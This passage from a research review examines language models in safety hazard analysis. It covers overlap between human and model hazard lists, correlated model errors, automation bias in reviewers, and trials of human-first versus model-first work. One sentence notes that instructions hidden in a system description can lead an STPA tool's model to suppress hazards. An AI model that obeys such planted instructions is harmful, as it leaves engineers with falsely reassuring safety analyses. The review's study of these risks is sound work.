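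A crash also doesn't show that a better system would have avoided it. Safa and colleagues give an example starting distance of 15 to 20 metres. If that is the distance to the point where the two cars meet, a car travelling at 10 metres per second gets there in 1.5 to 2 seconds. With the values used earlier for the mobile robot, it would need about 25 metres to stop. Steering might still help, but a crash that no driver could have prevented could count against the driving system. The York study has a similar problem with tiles that the robot cannot reach because the gap is too narrow. A robot that times out in such a room has failed at an impossible task. The real defect is that it doesn't detect that it is stuck, and sometimes pushes an obstacle out of the way instead.

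Researchers can test whether a crash was avoidable by running the same scene with a different system, or with the same system on different settings. Gao and colleagues did something similar by having a language model adjust a planner's priorities, such as how much weight it gives to its distance from obstacles. The collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4% on the same 400 scenarios, so more than half of the original crashes were avoidable, at least in the simulator. The planner, the scenes or both could be responsible for the rest, and comparing the results with a skilled human driver's in the same simulator would help.

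A simulation provides no evidence about conditions it doesn't model, and adding more runs doesn't help. A driving system could pass two thousand versions of a crash on a dry road and then slide on the first patch of ice. To discover that ice is missing, someone has to look outside the simulator, for example at records from real roads.

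## Overlap studies: whether models miss what people miss

Engineers can also look for conditions a team missed by comparing its list with a second team's list or with incident reports. Researchers have made both comparisons for human teams, mostly in hospitals. The results give a standard for language models to beat, because a company that wants a longer list can pay for another workshop instead.

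### Two workshops about one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two workshops took place on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators led both and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which the facilitator asks what-if questions about each task, such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. The other used a health-care version of failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA) and also rated each possible failure for likelihood and severity.

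The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group listed 72 in six. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial match. If a partial match counts as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the HFMEA group's. None of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

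The true overlap may be somewhat higher, because the matching looks strict in places. The researchers found no match for the HFMEA item "document incorrect dose", although the SWIFT list included entering the dose incorrectly in the record. The two researchers who did the matching also agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But even with looser matching, each group would have found many risks that the other missed.

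Some dangers were missing from both lists. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it hardly came up in either workshop. Nobody mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues think the shared diagram was a central problem because it covered only tasks under the service's direct control. Two groups can therefore miss the same large area of risk even when their lists have little in common.

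### Teams with more time

Two hospital teams that analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin agreed roughly as little as the clinic groups did. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

Experienced engineers' hazard lists overlapped much more. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with vehicle-mounted equipment. Halfway through the competition, one log had no entry for excessive vibration and the other had none for inadequate ventilation, though both hazards look obvious. By the end, the two logs were nearly the same.

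| What the teams analysed | Items on each list | Items in common | Share of the other list that each team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin clinic | 61 and 72 | 17 in full, 11 in part | 32% and 37% |
| Two antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 34% and 34% |
| Defence equipment, halfway | 46 and 40 | 22 | 55% and 48% |
| Defence equipment, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 85% and 88% |

Part of the rise between the last two rows has little to do with better analysis. The halfway logs included hazards of optional features that the project later abandoned, and a different auditor made the final comparison and may have matched items more freely. Still, each contractor had experienced safety analysts and spent about 350 hours on tasks related to hazard identification, whereas the clinic groups were new to their methods and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. The contractors were also listing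 hazards of the whole equipment, while the hospital teams were listing failures at individual steps, which gave them many more possible items and so more room to differ.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, gives a similarly high figure for chemical plants. When it had two equally expert teams analyse the same unit, 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The account is undated and has no counts, and the company has an interest in showing that HAZOP works. The company reports a much larger gap in its audits, where more than 80% of HAZOPs left out start-up, shutdown and other non-routine operations, which it says account for 70% to 80% of major accidents. Two expert teams could therefore agree on every scenario for normal operation and both leave out start-up.

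### What incident reports contained

Incident reports can sometimes reveal hazards that both teams missed, which comparing their two lists cannot do. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the two antibiotic lists against 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the 22 (41%) were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the records. The reports predated the analysis, so the teams could have learned about omitted doses from their own hospitals' database.

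Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, compared the failures a hospital team had listed with the incidents staff later reported. The team, at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had listed 23 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. Staff then reported incidents on screens with a button for each listed failure and another for anything new. In 15 months they filed 133 relevant reports, of which 91 fitted 11 of the listed failures and 42 (32%) fitted none. Nobody reported the other 12 listed failures.

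The analysts derived 16 new failures from the 42 unmatched reports. In one, an administrator mistypes a patient's date of birth, fails to find the existing record and creates a duplicate. The risk scores of the new failures did not differ significantly from those of the original 23, so the team had not missed only trivial problems.

Other sources give similar rates. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites a study in which an institution's own analysis had failed to predict 42% of its reported incidents. Caseley and colleagues cite older experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) describes chemical accidents in which the analysis had missed hazards, but gives no rate.

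In these comparisons, human lists omitted roughly three or four in ten of the recorded incidents or hazards, so there are many left for a model to find. A second team could find some of them too. Adding some valid items to one team's list therefore doesn't show that a model does better than a second team would.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

If different models missed different things, a company could fill gaps cheaply by consulting several of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In results from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

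Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the smaller collection and 7 points more often in the larger one. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

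Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But people also fall for attractive wrong answers, and neither study compares the models with people answering the same questions, so the results do not show that models share more errors than human experts do.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of language models and people. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that gap may arise because every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, even if none of them overlooked anything. The human range also comes from earlier research, so a fair test would need people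 to forecast the same 568 questions.

### One common idea and many rare ones

Open-ended writing is closer to hazard analysis than multiple-choice questions are, because a hazard analyst has to think of the possible answers rather than choose from a list. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

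*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. Another 23 comparisons appeared in at most six answers each.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the way *Artificial Hivemind* measures sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* scores how similar answers are in meaning and treats anything above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also score above 0.8, because both answers respond to the same request. The same weakness made a poor HAZOP worksheet look like an expert's. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often,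 so some convergence is real. "Time is a river" is a very old human metaphor, though, and it is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied.

Rare ideas matter most for a hazard list, since a team probably already has the common ones. To estimate what repeating a prompt would produce, suppose that each new answer is a random draw from the 750. Two draws would include at least one river 96% of the time. A glacier, which appeared in 2.9% of the answers, would turn up in ten draws about 25% of the time and in 50 draws about 77% of the time. An engineer who sees nothing new after ten runs may therefore have exhausted only the common ideas. Further runs would yield new items more and more slowly, and the engineer would have to read more repeats to find each one.

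Asking a model for several ideas at once may produce rare ones sooner. Of the 37 comparisons in the experiment, 26 appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor, and most of those answers came from five of the models. Hazard prompts usually ask for a list, so they may produce more variety than the river figure suggests.

### A blind spot on a safety task

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found that five models shared a weakness on a task much closer to hazard analysis. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and the small Llama 3.1 8B were given sensor data from 60 scenarios. They were nearly perfect at detecting when one sensor exceeded its safety limit, but none consistently gave an early warning when several readings were high together and each was still under its limit.

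A real example might be pressure, temperature and gas concentration rising slowly in the same room. Iqbal did not test people, but they could well have the same weakness. A HAZOP team considers one parameter at a time, and many alarms trigger on a single limit. If both the team and the model look for single limits, the model's list won't help with this kind of hazard.

### Similar limitations from models, different ones from experts

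*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares overlap among models with overlap among experts, but for a different task, appraising medical research. Three experts read each of 24 papers on whether a virus resembling a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer. GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same papers and answered the same questions.

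When asked about a paper's limitations, the models tended to name similar ones, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. The models also tended to leave out the same points, including the sample size and the country where the research took place. GPT-5 scored how much the answers overlapped and may have overrated texts written in a style like its own. But the researchers also compared the answers by hand and saw the same pattern in what the models omitted and added.

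In 67 of 75 written answers, GPT-5 omitted something the experts had mentioned, but in 62 it added something the paper supported but the experts had not mentioned. Each model also tended to combine points from several experts instead of agreeing with just one. If hazard analysis works the same way, the first model could add a lot to a team's list, but a second model would then add less than another expert would.

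### Why the gaps might coincide

Models learn from analyses and accident reports that people wrote, so they may repeat the writers' habits. GPT-4o's aircraft-brake analysis echoed a handbook example, and the model that Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned on old security analyses added no risks. Human habits might also explain the procedural safeguards in the worksheets that Lee and colleagues studied, or the absence of bends and wet roads from SAFARI's event descriptions, though neither study tested this.

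However, a model trained on human text won't necessarily repeat a particular team's omissions, because people have written a lot about what teams forget. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) publishes a list of common misses in process hazard analyses, such as where a relief valve discharges. Omitted doses are a well-known problem in hospitals, so a model might easily have reminded the antibiotic teams of them. A model is less likely to help with a danger that nobody has described.

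The system description is a stronger reason to expect models and people to miss the same problems. In the warfarin study, two separate groups using different methods both missed problems outside the diagram. A model that received only this diagram would have had little reason to mention family doctors. One of the new failures at Erlangen depended on how often a patient-identification system refreshed its data. For example, if it refreshed every 15 seconds, staff might start the next patient's treatment before the system withdrew its clearance. No analyst or model could work that out from a description that omitted the refresh rate.

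### Why they might differ

Models may catch what a team misses because their training text covers far more industries than any team has worked in. The research-appraisal study gives this argument some support. For instance, the models' additions included the point that preserved tissue loses genetic material over time, which could affect a test for a virus. Making that point requires knowledge from outside the paper. In hazard analysis, the 79 new radiotherapy failures in Nair and colleagues' study also give the argument some support, although team members steered the models and chose which suggestions to keep.

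Models also don't get tired, but it is unclear how much fatigue harms human lists. The SWIFT group in the warfarin study listed 16 risks for the first task and 5 for the last. The HFMEA group, which worked for much longer, listed 8 for the first and 12 for the last. Differences between the tasks may explain more of these numbers than fatigue does.

Long documents cause a similar problem for models. In the research-appraisal study, a human reader had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 found only one of them when given the full papers, but 12 when given just the sections that contained them. In the full papers, it also found five contradictions that the human reader had missed. A model may therefore overlook a conflict between two pages of a long design document that it could explain if shown just those two pages.

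Engineers may also trust a design because they made it. A model has no career or reputation invested in the product, but it can still take the designers' word, and may accept a claim such as "the brake monitor is fully redundant" as readily as the engineer who wrote it. Several models in the research-appraisal study, GPT-5 Nano most of all, gave a paper's own declaration of no conflict of interest as a reason for finding none. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a more serious version among the hazards of its own STPA tool, in which instructions hidden in a system description lead the model to play down or suppress hazards.

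### Ways to get a more varied list

Researchers have measured several ways to make answers more varied or to recover missed items, mostly outside hazard analysis:

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting any of 15 models' answers instead of the majority's | Questions on Colombian law | 84.3% right | 98.4% with at least one right answer |
| Asking for less predictable answers | Metaphors | Most common idea in 48% of classifiable answers | 34% to 35% |
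| Showing GPT-5 the relevant section instead of the full paper | Finding contradictions | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Adding incident reports to a human team's list | Radiotherapy | 23 failures | 39 failures |

The Colombian result is a good reason not to choose hazards by majority vote among models. The majority answer from the 15 models was right less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one model almost always gave the right answer, perhaps sometimes by guessing. A vote keeps the items that most models suggest, which are probably the ones a team already has. Pooling all the lists keeps the rare items too, along with every model's errors. The software that merges the lists can also make mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that a tool comparing only wording may count one finding twice or drop it.

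Assigned roles had a weaker effect than some of the scores suggest. In one prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how widely the answers spread in meaning more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Many of the new answers were also hard to classify. An engineer who asks a model to think like a night cleaner or a maintenance fitter may likewise get the same hazards in different words, so counting distinct hazards is a better way to measure variety than judging by the wording.

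Some evidence from safety and security analysis supports open-ended prompts and retrieval. Qi and colleagues got slightly more correct items with general prompting advice than with a strict STPA template. In tests by Esposito and colleagues, models added accepted risks more often when they could consult security rules and standards.

Incident reports are probably the best source of new items, because each one describes something that happened. The Erlangen list grew by 70% from such reports, without a language model. A model could read far more reports than a hospital's staff, including reports from other hospitals, and suggest which ones might apply. But reports contain only what someone noticed and wrote down, and a new type of system has few reports.

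Widening the description may matter as much as changing the language model. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope of an analysis and reviewing them regularly to see whether the scope should change. Before asking a model for hazards, an engineer could ask it to list the people, neighbouring systems and phases of operation that a diagram leaves out, though none of these studies tested that.

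None of them directly measured how much coverage a model adds on a real system, either. Nair and colleagues came closest, but they could not know how many failures both the experts and the models had missed, so their 79 items cannot be expressed as a share of all real failures. The Erlangen records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a model the description of the treatment process that the original team used, without the later reports, and count how many of the 16 failures appear in its output. A second human team could do the same for comparison. But the 16 failures have been public since 2024, so the researchers would need a model trained before then or records from a hospital that has not yet published them.

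## What a machine-written list does to the people who review it

The overlap studies compare the team's list and the model's list as separate products. In practice, an engineer often reads the model's list first and then looks for what it lacks. If reading it makes the engineer search less, the final analysis can be worse than one written without a model, even when every item the model added is real.

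In the invented system with 100 hazards, the team's misses were independent of the model's, so the team found 32 of the 40 hazards that the model missed, which brought the combined list to 92. If the team instead starts from the model's list, spends most of its time checking it, and finds only 15 of those 40, the final list has 75 hazards, five fewer than the 80 the team found without help.

### The competence shadow

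In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) names this effect and gives a mathematical theory of it. The theory builds on two older findings from psychology, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later judgement, even when people know they should adjust it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking independently.

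His running example is a humanoid robot that looks after elderly people at home. A model that learned from general robotics texts might sort the robot's hazards into mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from those headings can easily add another collision, but is less likely to think about how someone with dementia might misunderstand the robot. Thomas's satellite session showed that a model's output can be plausible and wrong. Siddique worries more about a list that is right but incomplete, because a reviewer who checks every item will find no errors.

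The engineer also has to divide the available time between checking the listed items and searching for missing ones. Checking tends to get more of it because, unlike searching, it has a clear end and shows visible progress. An engineer who does find a missing item may doubt it because it was absent from the output of a system that has processed far more safety analyses. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

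Siddique gives each of these four effects a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in his example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of hazards an analyst finds without a model | 0.85 |
| m | Share of hazards the model finds | 0.65 |
| α | Share of possible hazards still within reach after the model's framing | 0.8 |
| β | Share of effort left for searching instead of checking | 0.3 |
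| η | Share of findings absent from the model's list that the engineer keeps | 0.7 |
| γ | Share of the original time left | 0.6 |

(He writes h and m as q with subscripts.) If one analyst reviews the model's list, the expected share of hazards in the final analysis, Q, is:

Q = m + (1 − m) × α × β × η × γ × h

The analyst keeps the 65% that the model found. If the list had no effect on the analyst's own search, the analyst would also find 85% of the remaining 35%, for a total of 94.8%. Framing reduces this total to 88.8%, the loss of search time reduces it to 72.1%, doubt to 70.0%, and the shorter schedule to 68.0%. One analyst working without the model would have found 85%.

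Siddique chose the values for illustration and states that they are not measurements from safety engineering. The largest drop comes from β and depends on the assumption that an engineer who puts in 30% of the search effort finds 30% as much. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early. In the warfarin study, the group given three times as long listed only 11 more risks, although it also had to rate them.

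The direction of the result depends less on the exact values. With these values of h and m, the reviewed list falls below 85% whenever the product of the four factors is below about 0.67. Siddique's values give a product of 0.10, but four losses of 10% each would already give 0.66. Several mild effects could therefore cancel the benefit of a model that is clearly weaker than the analyst.

### Four ways to combine people and a model

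The 68% figure applies when the model writes a draft and a person reviews it. Siddique calls this arrangement the unexamined default in current research, and counts the pre-filled HAZOP worksheets that Elhosary and Moselhi propose as an example. He compares it with three other arrangements.

Separate analyses keep everyone's work hidden until the end. Three analysts and the model each analyse the system, then a lead analyst merges the lists. Nobody sees the model's output while searching, so its framing has no effect. The formula is:

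Q = 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − m)

Here k is the number of analysts, ρ is how strongly the hazards people miss are related to those the model misses, and s is the probability of a shared blind spot. Siddique uses k = 3, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.4, which gives 88%. The term ρs equals 12%, so Siddique assumes that 12% of hazards escape everyone, however many analysts take part.

A company can also restrict the model to paperwork, such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards:

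Q = h(1 − εδ)

In this formula, ε is the probability that the model's paperwork interferes with the safety reasoning, and δ is the share of hazards affected when it does. For example, a model that shortens a hazard description to fit a template might delete the condition in which the hazard occurs. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.5, the result is 84%. It cannot exceed the analyst's own 85%, because the model contributes no hazards.

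In the last arrangement, the analyst finishes a first analysis alone and then asks the model for gaps:

Q = h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − r) × m

The symbol a is the share of the model's valid new suggestions that the analyst accepts, and r measures how far the analyst's list constrains the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the model adds nothing). With a = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the result is 90%, the highest of the four.

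### Checking the arithmetic

Some of these figures change when recalculated from Siddique's own formulas:

| Quantity | Printed figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards a model must find before model-first work matches one analyst alone | 74% | 83.6% |
| Separate analyses, three analysts and the model | 88% | 87.9% |
| Separate analyses, three analysts without the model | None | 87.8% |
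| Separate analyses, one analyst and the model | None | 84.3% |
| One analyst without the model, by the same formula | 85% (the baseline) | 77.5% |
| Human first, with 15% less time | None | 81.1% |
| Human first, with 40% less time | None | 66.6% |

The first row is wrong. If g is the product αβηγ, model-first work does no harm exactly when m ≥ h(1 − g) / (1 − gh). With g = 0.1008, that threshold is 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143, or 83.6%. A model that finds 78% of hazards would pass the printed threshold, but the final analysis would contain only about 80%. The correction strengthens Siddique's case against model-first work, because the model has to find nearly as many hazards as the analyst.

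The 88% for separate analyses is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the result for three analysts and a model, while the baseline is one analyst. Almost all of the gain comes from the two extra people. The model adds about 0.2 percentage points to the formula's result for three analysts, but nearly seven points for one analyst, from 77.5% to 84.3%. A small company with a single safety engineer could therefore benefit much more from the model than one that already runs several independent analyses.

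The 90% also doesn't show that having the human work first is better than having the human and the model work separately, because only the formula for separate analyses includes shared blind spots. With those removed (ρ = 0), one analyst and the model working separately would find 94.8%.

The analyst's time matters even more. Siddique's definition of human-first work includes the effect of a shorter schedule on the analyst's first pass, but his formula leaves it out. Multiplying h by 0.85, the value he suggests for separate analyses, lowers the result to 81.1%. If managers cut the time by 40%, as in his model-first example, the result is 66.6%, slightly below the 68% for model-first work. By this theory, human-first work helps only if the analyst still has time to do it.

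### Experiments with reviewers

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field study, an early experiment on professionals, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants. According to Siddique, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities and raised it on others. He treats this as direct evidence that the way people work with a model determines whether it helps, but the contrast he describes is between tasks, so it is better evidence that a model can mislead people where it is weak.

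Software developers reviewing code are a closer parallel to engineers reviewing a hazard list. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, put 48 faults into 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: with no help, with a list of issues from GPT-4, or with a list that contained every planted fault. The researchers presented the last list as machine-generated, although they had written it themselves and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

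| Measure | No list | GPT-4's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code covered by all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's lists contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from them found hardly any of the others. One fault GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. These developers reported more issues overall, but independent developers rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted faults. Even the complete list did not save time, because developers still had to read and check it, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

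If GPT-4 and the developers missed faults independently, combining GPT-4's 42% with the developers' 50% should have produced about 71%. The actual figure was 50%, which is consistent with a competence shadow. In Siddique's model-first formula, that result corresponds to developers keeping only about 28% of their usual ability to find faults missing from the list. The 28% is a rough estimate because it mixes means and medians.

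Blind spots shared by GPT-4 and the developers could produce the same 50% even if the list didn't affect the developers' attention. If GPT-4 found only faults that they would have found anyway, its list would add nothing to their reviews. But where the developers commented in the code suggests that the list did steer their attention. Those without a list commented on different places from one another, while those with a list mostly stayed near the places it mentioned. This pattern doesn't show how many faults they missed as a result.

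The study was also small, and its main estimate is uncertain enough that GPT-4's list could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given fault. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the list only after the developer has finished a manual review, but they did not test this order.

### A list that taught people to look further

*Farsight* (2024) found a more encouraging effect in an experiment on anticipating harm from AI applications. It describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest uses of a planned application, the people each use affects, and the harm they might suffer. Forty-two Google employees who build AI applications took part, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then analysed a program that detects toxic text, using either the full tool, a simpler version of it, or a written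 guide based on existing methods. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The group with the written guide named 0.1 fewer. The 28 participants who tried both a tool and the guide also listed about four more harms while using the tool than while using the guide, counting only the machine-written suggestions they chose to keep.

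The suggestions often gave people new ideas. The tool listed online moderators as possible users of the toxicity detector and, separately, hate groups that might use it to find recruits. One participant connected the two and added that moderators could receive death threats from such groups. Before using the tools, most participants started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the application and how.

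That is also framing, but it widened the search because the participants had little method of their own. On average, they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5. An experienced safety engineer already thinks about users and misuse, and may lose more by adopting a model's categories.

The number of harms rose, but their average likelihood and severity ratings did not change significantly. Seven raters judged the 989 collected harms, with three raters for each harm, without knowing which aid had produced them. They agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (average kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the ratings could have hidden a real difference. The experiment also had no list of harms that people should have found, so it could not measure what the tool's categories led them to overlook.

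### What a test with safety engineers would need

Researchers have mostly tested the models rather than the models' effect on engineers. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) reviews work on safety arguments and finds eight papers that tested effectiveness. In those papers, researchers quizzed models about notation, checked whether models could reproduce a human-made document, or compared models and prompts. None measured whether an engineer finds fewer problems after reading the output. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to engineers' use of language models and proposed training and validation practices, but they note that the effect of these practices still needs testing.

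Security researchers have designed experiments that come closer. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which four groups of participants judge which threats on a ready-made list of security threats are realistic. Two of the groups can consult a language model. The experiment can test whether a model helps people reject unrealistic threats, but not whether it makes them stop looking for threats missing from the list.

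*Beyond Automation* (2026) uses a design better suited to that question. The researchers paired 40 penetration testers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, mainly by experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with a language model. All the testers worked on the same environment for eight hours, and the researchers used fixed criteria to decide which findings were distinct and how severe they were.

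Hazard researchers could copy this design and add a third group that sees the model's list only after a first pass. They would also need records of real incidents, such as those from Erlangen, to count what each group missed. Comparing only the length of the lists would favor the group that produced the most text.

### Does it matter who goes first?

Some tools are designed to keep the engineer searching after the model has produced its list. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* has instructions to ask for additions and corrections after each major section, warn that it may have missed hazards in particular areas, and invite the engineer to suggest more. This may help, but the engineer has already read the list by then, and the model chooses which areas to mention.

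Medical researchers have tested the stronger remedy of making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An image-recognition system, not a language model, estimated how likely each finding was. Some radiologists saw its estimates together with the X-ray, while others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

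The radiologists who answered before seeing the system's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. They rarely changed their diagnosis when the system disagreed. This protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice, and the system was more accurate than they were. Siddique's human-first formula assumes that analysts accept 70% of the model's valid new suggestions, which may be too optimistic if safety engineers behave like these radiologists.

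Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. Safety engineers might likewise be harder to sway about an obvious catastrophe than about a less dramatic hazard. But the radiologists worked through a fixed list of 33 findings and did not have to think of the possibilities themselves. Anchoring could have a larger effect in hazard analysis, where reviewers may never think of a hazard that is missing from the machine-written list.

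Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found that doctors did use a second opinion. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own answers. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model came second and 85% when it came first. The difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the model-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

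These results fit the condition in Siddique's theory, but not a general rule that the model should never go first. The condition is met because GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, better than the 75% scored by the doctors without its help. If the scores are treated as the values of h and m, a model would need to reach only about 73% for model-first work to match the doctors' unaided score, even with his pessimistic values for the shadow.

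*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a larger benefit with a newer model. Clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the model's suggestions, compared with 37.2% without. The suggestions rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians must have rejected many correct suggestions. An engineer who deletes a valid but unfamiliar hazard would make the same mistake. Siddique's model-first formula has no term for such rejections, because it assumes that reviewers keep every real hazard the model finds.

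The human-first order has one advantage in hazard analysis that it lacks in diagnosis. A doctor limited to three diagnoses has to drop one to adopt the model's suggestion, but a safety engineer can add the model's hazards to the existing list and lose only the time spent reading them.

### The model as challenger

When the analyst works first, the model is used instead to look for gaps in the existing work. In *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, Shentu and Trapp (2026) propose this order for fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and branch into its possible causes. The analyst builds the tree, and the model suggests further causes beneath the existing ones. They use a lane-keeping system as their example and consider it essential that the analyst still leads the analysis.

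In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 171 objections to two industrial assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The developers of each case confirmed that 25% of the objections were reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument. One objection was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous loss of the particle beam.

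In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) explains why he considers it safer to use a model for objections than for answers. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic brakes work at night, and the model replies that they do because the car has infrared sensors. If the car has none, an engineer who trusts the answer gains false confidence. If the model instead raises a false objection, the engineer doubts and investigates something that turns out to be fine. This is less dangerous than false reassurance, but it takes time, and a long list of weak objections could use up the hours needed to look for real gaps.

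Viger also reports a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated objections to their cases and found the model especially useful as a check after a first pass. People alone identified about 23% of the objections, and the model alone about 30%. If both percentages refer to the same pool, both found the remaining 47%. This is some of the best evidence that a model can complement people in safety work, although eight people is a small sample and an accepted objection may still be unimportant.

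Experts also disagree about what makes an objection good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the scores two reviewers gave the 171 objections. The reviewers had given each objection separate scores for how well it described the problem, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. Their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to moderate, and the highest kappa was 0.442. In the cruise-control case, they gave the same score for the reason in 42 of 75 objections, about as often as expected by chance. The acceptance rate for a model's suggestions therefore depends partly on who reviews them.

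Siddique raises a different concern, that a model in the challenger role may stay within the analyst's framing of the problem. If a fault tree for a car leaving its lane has branches only for the camera and the steering motor, the model can add many causes under both and still not suggest that the driver might fail to take over. The tree would look more complete but still lack a branch for the driver.

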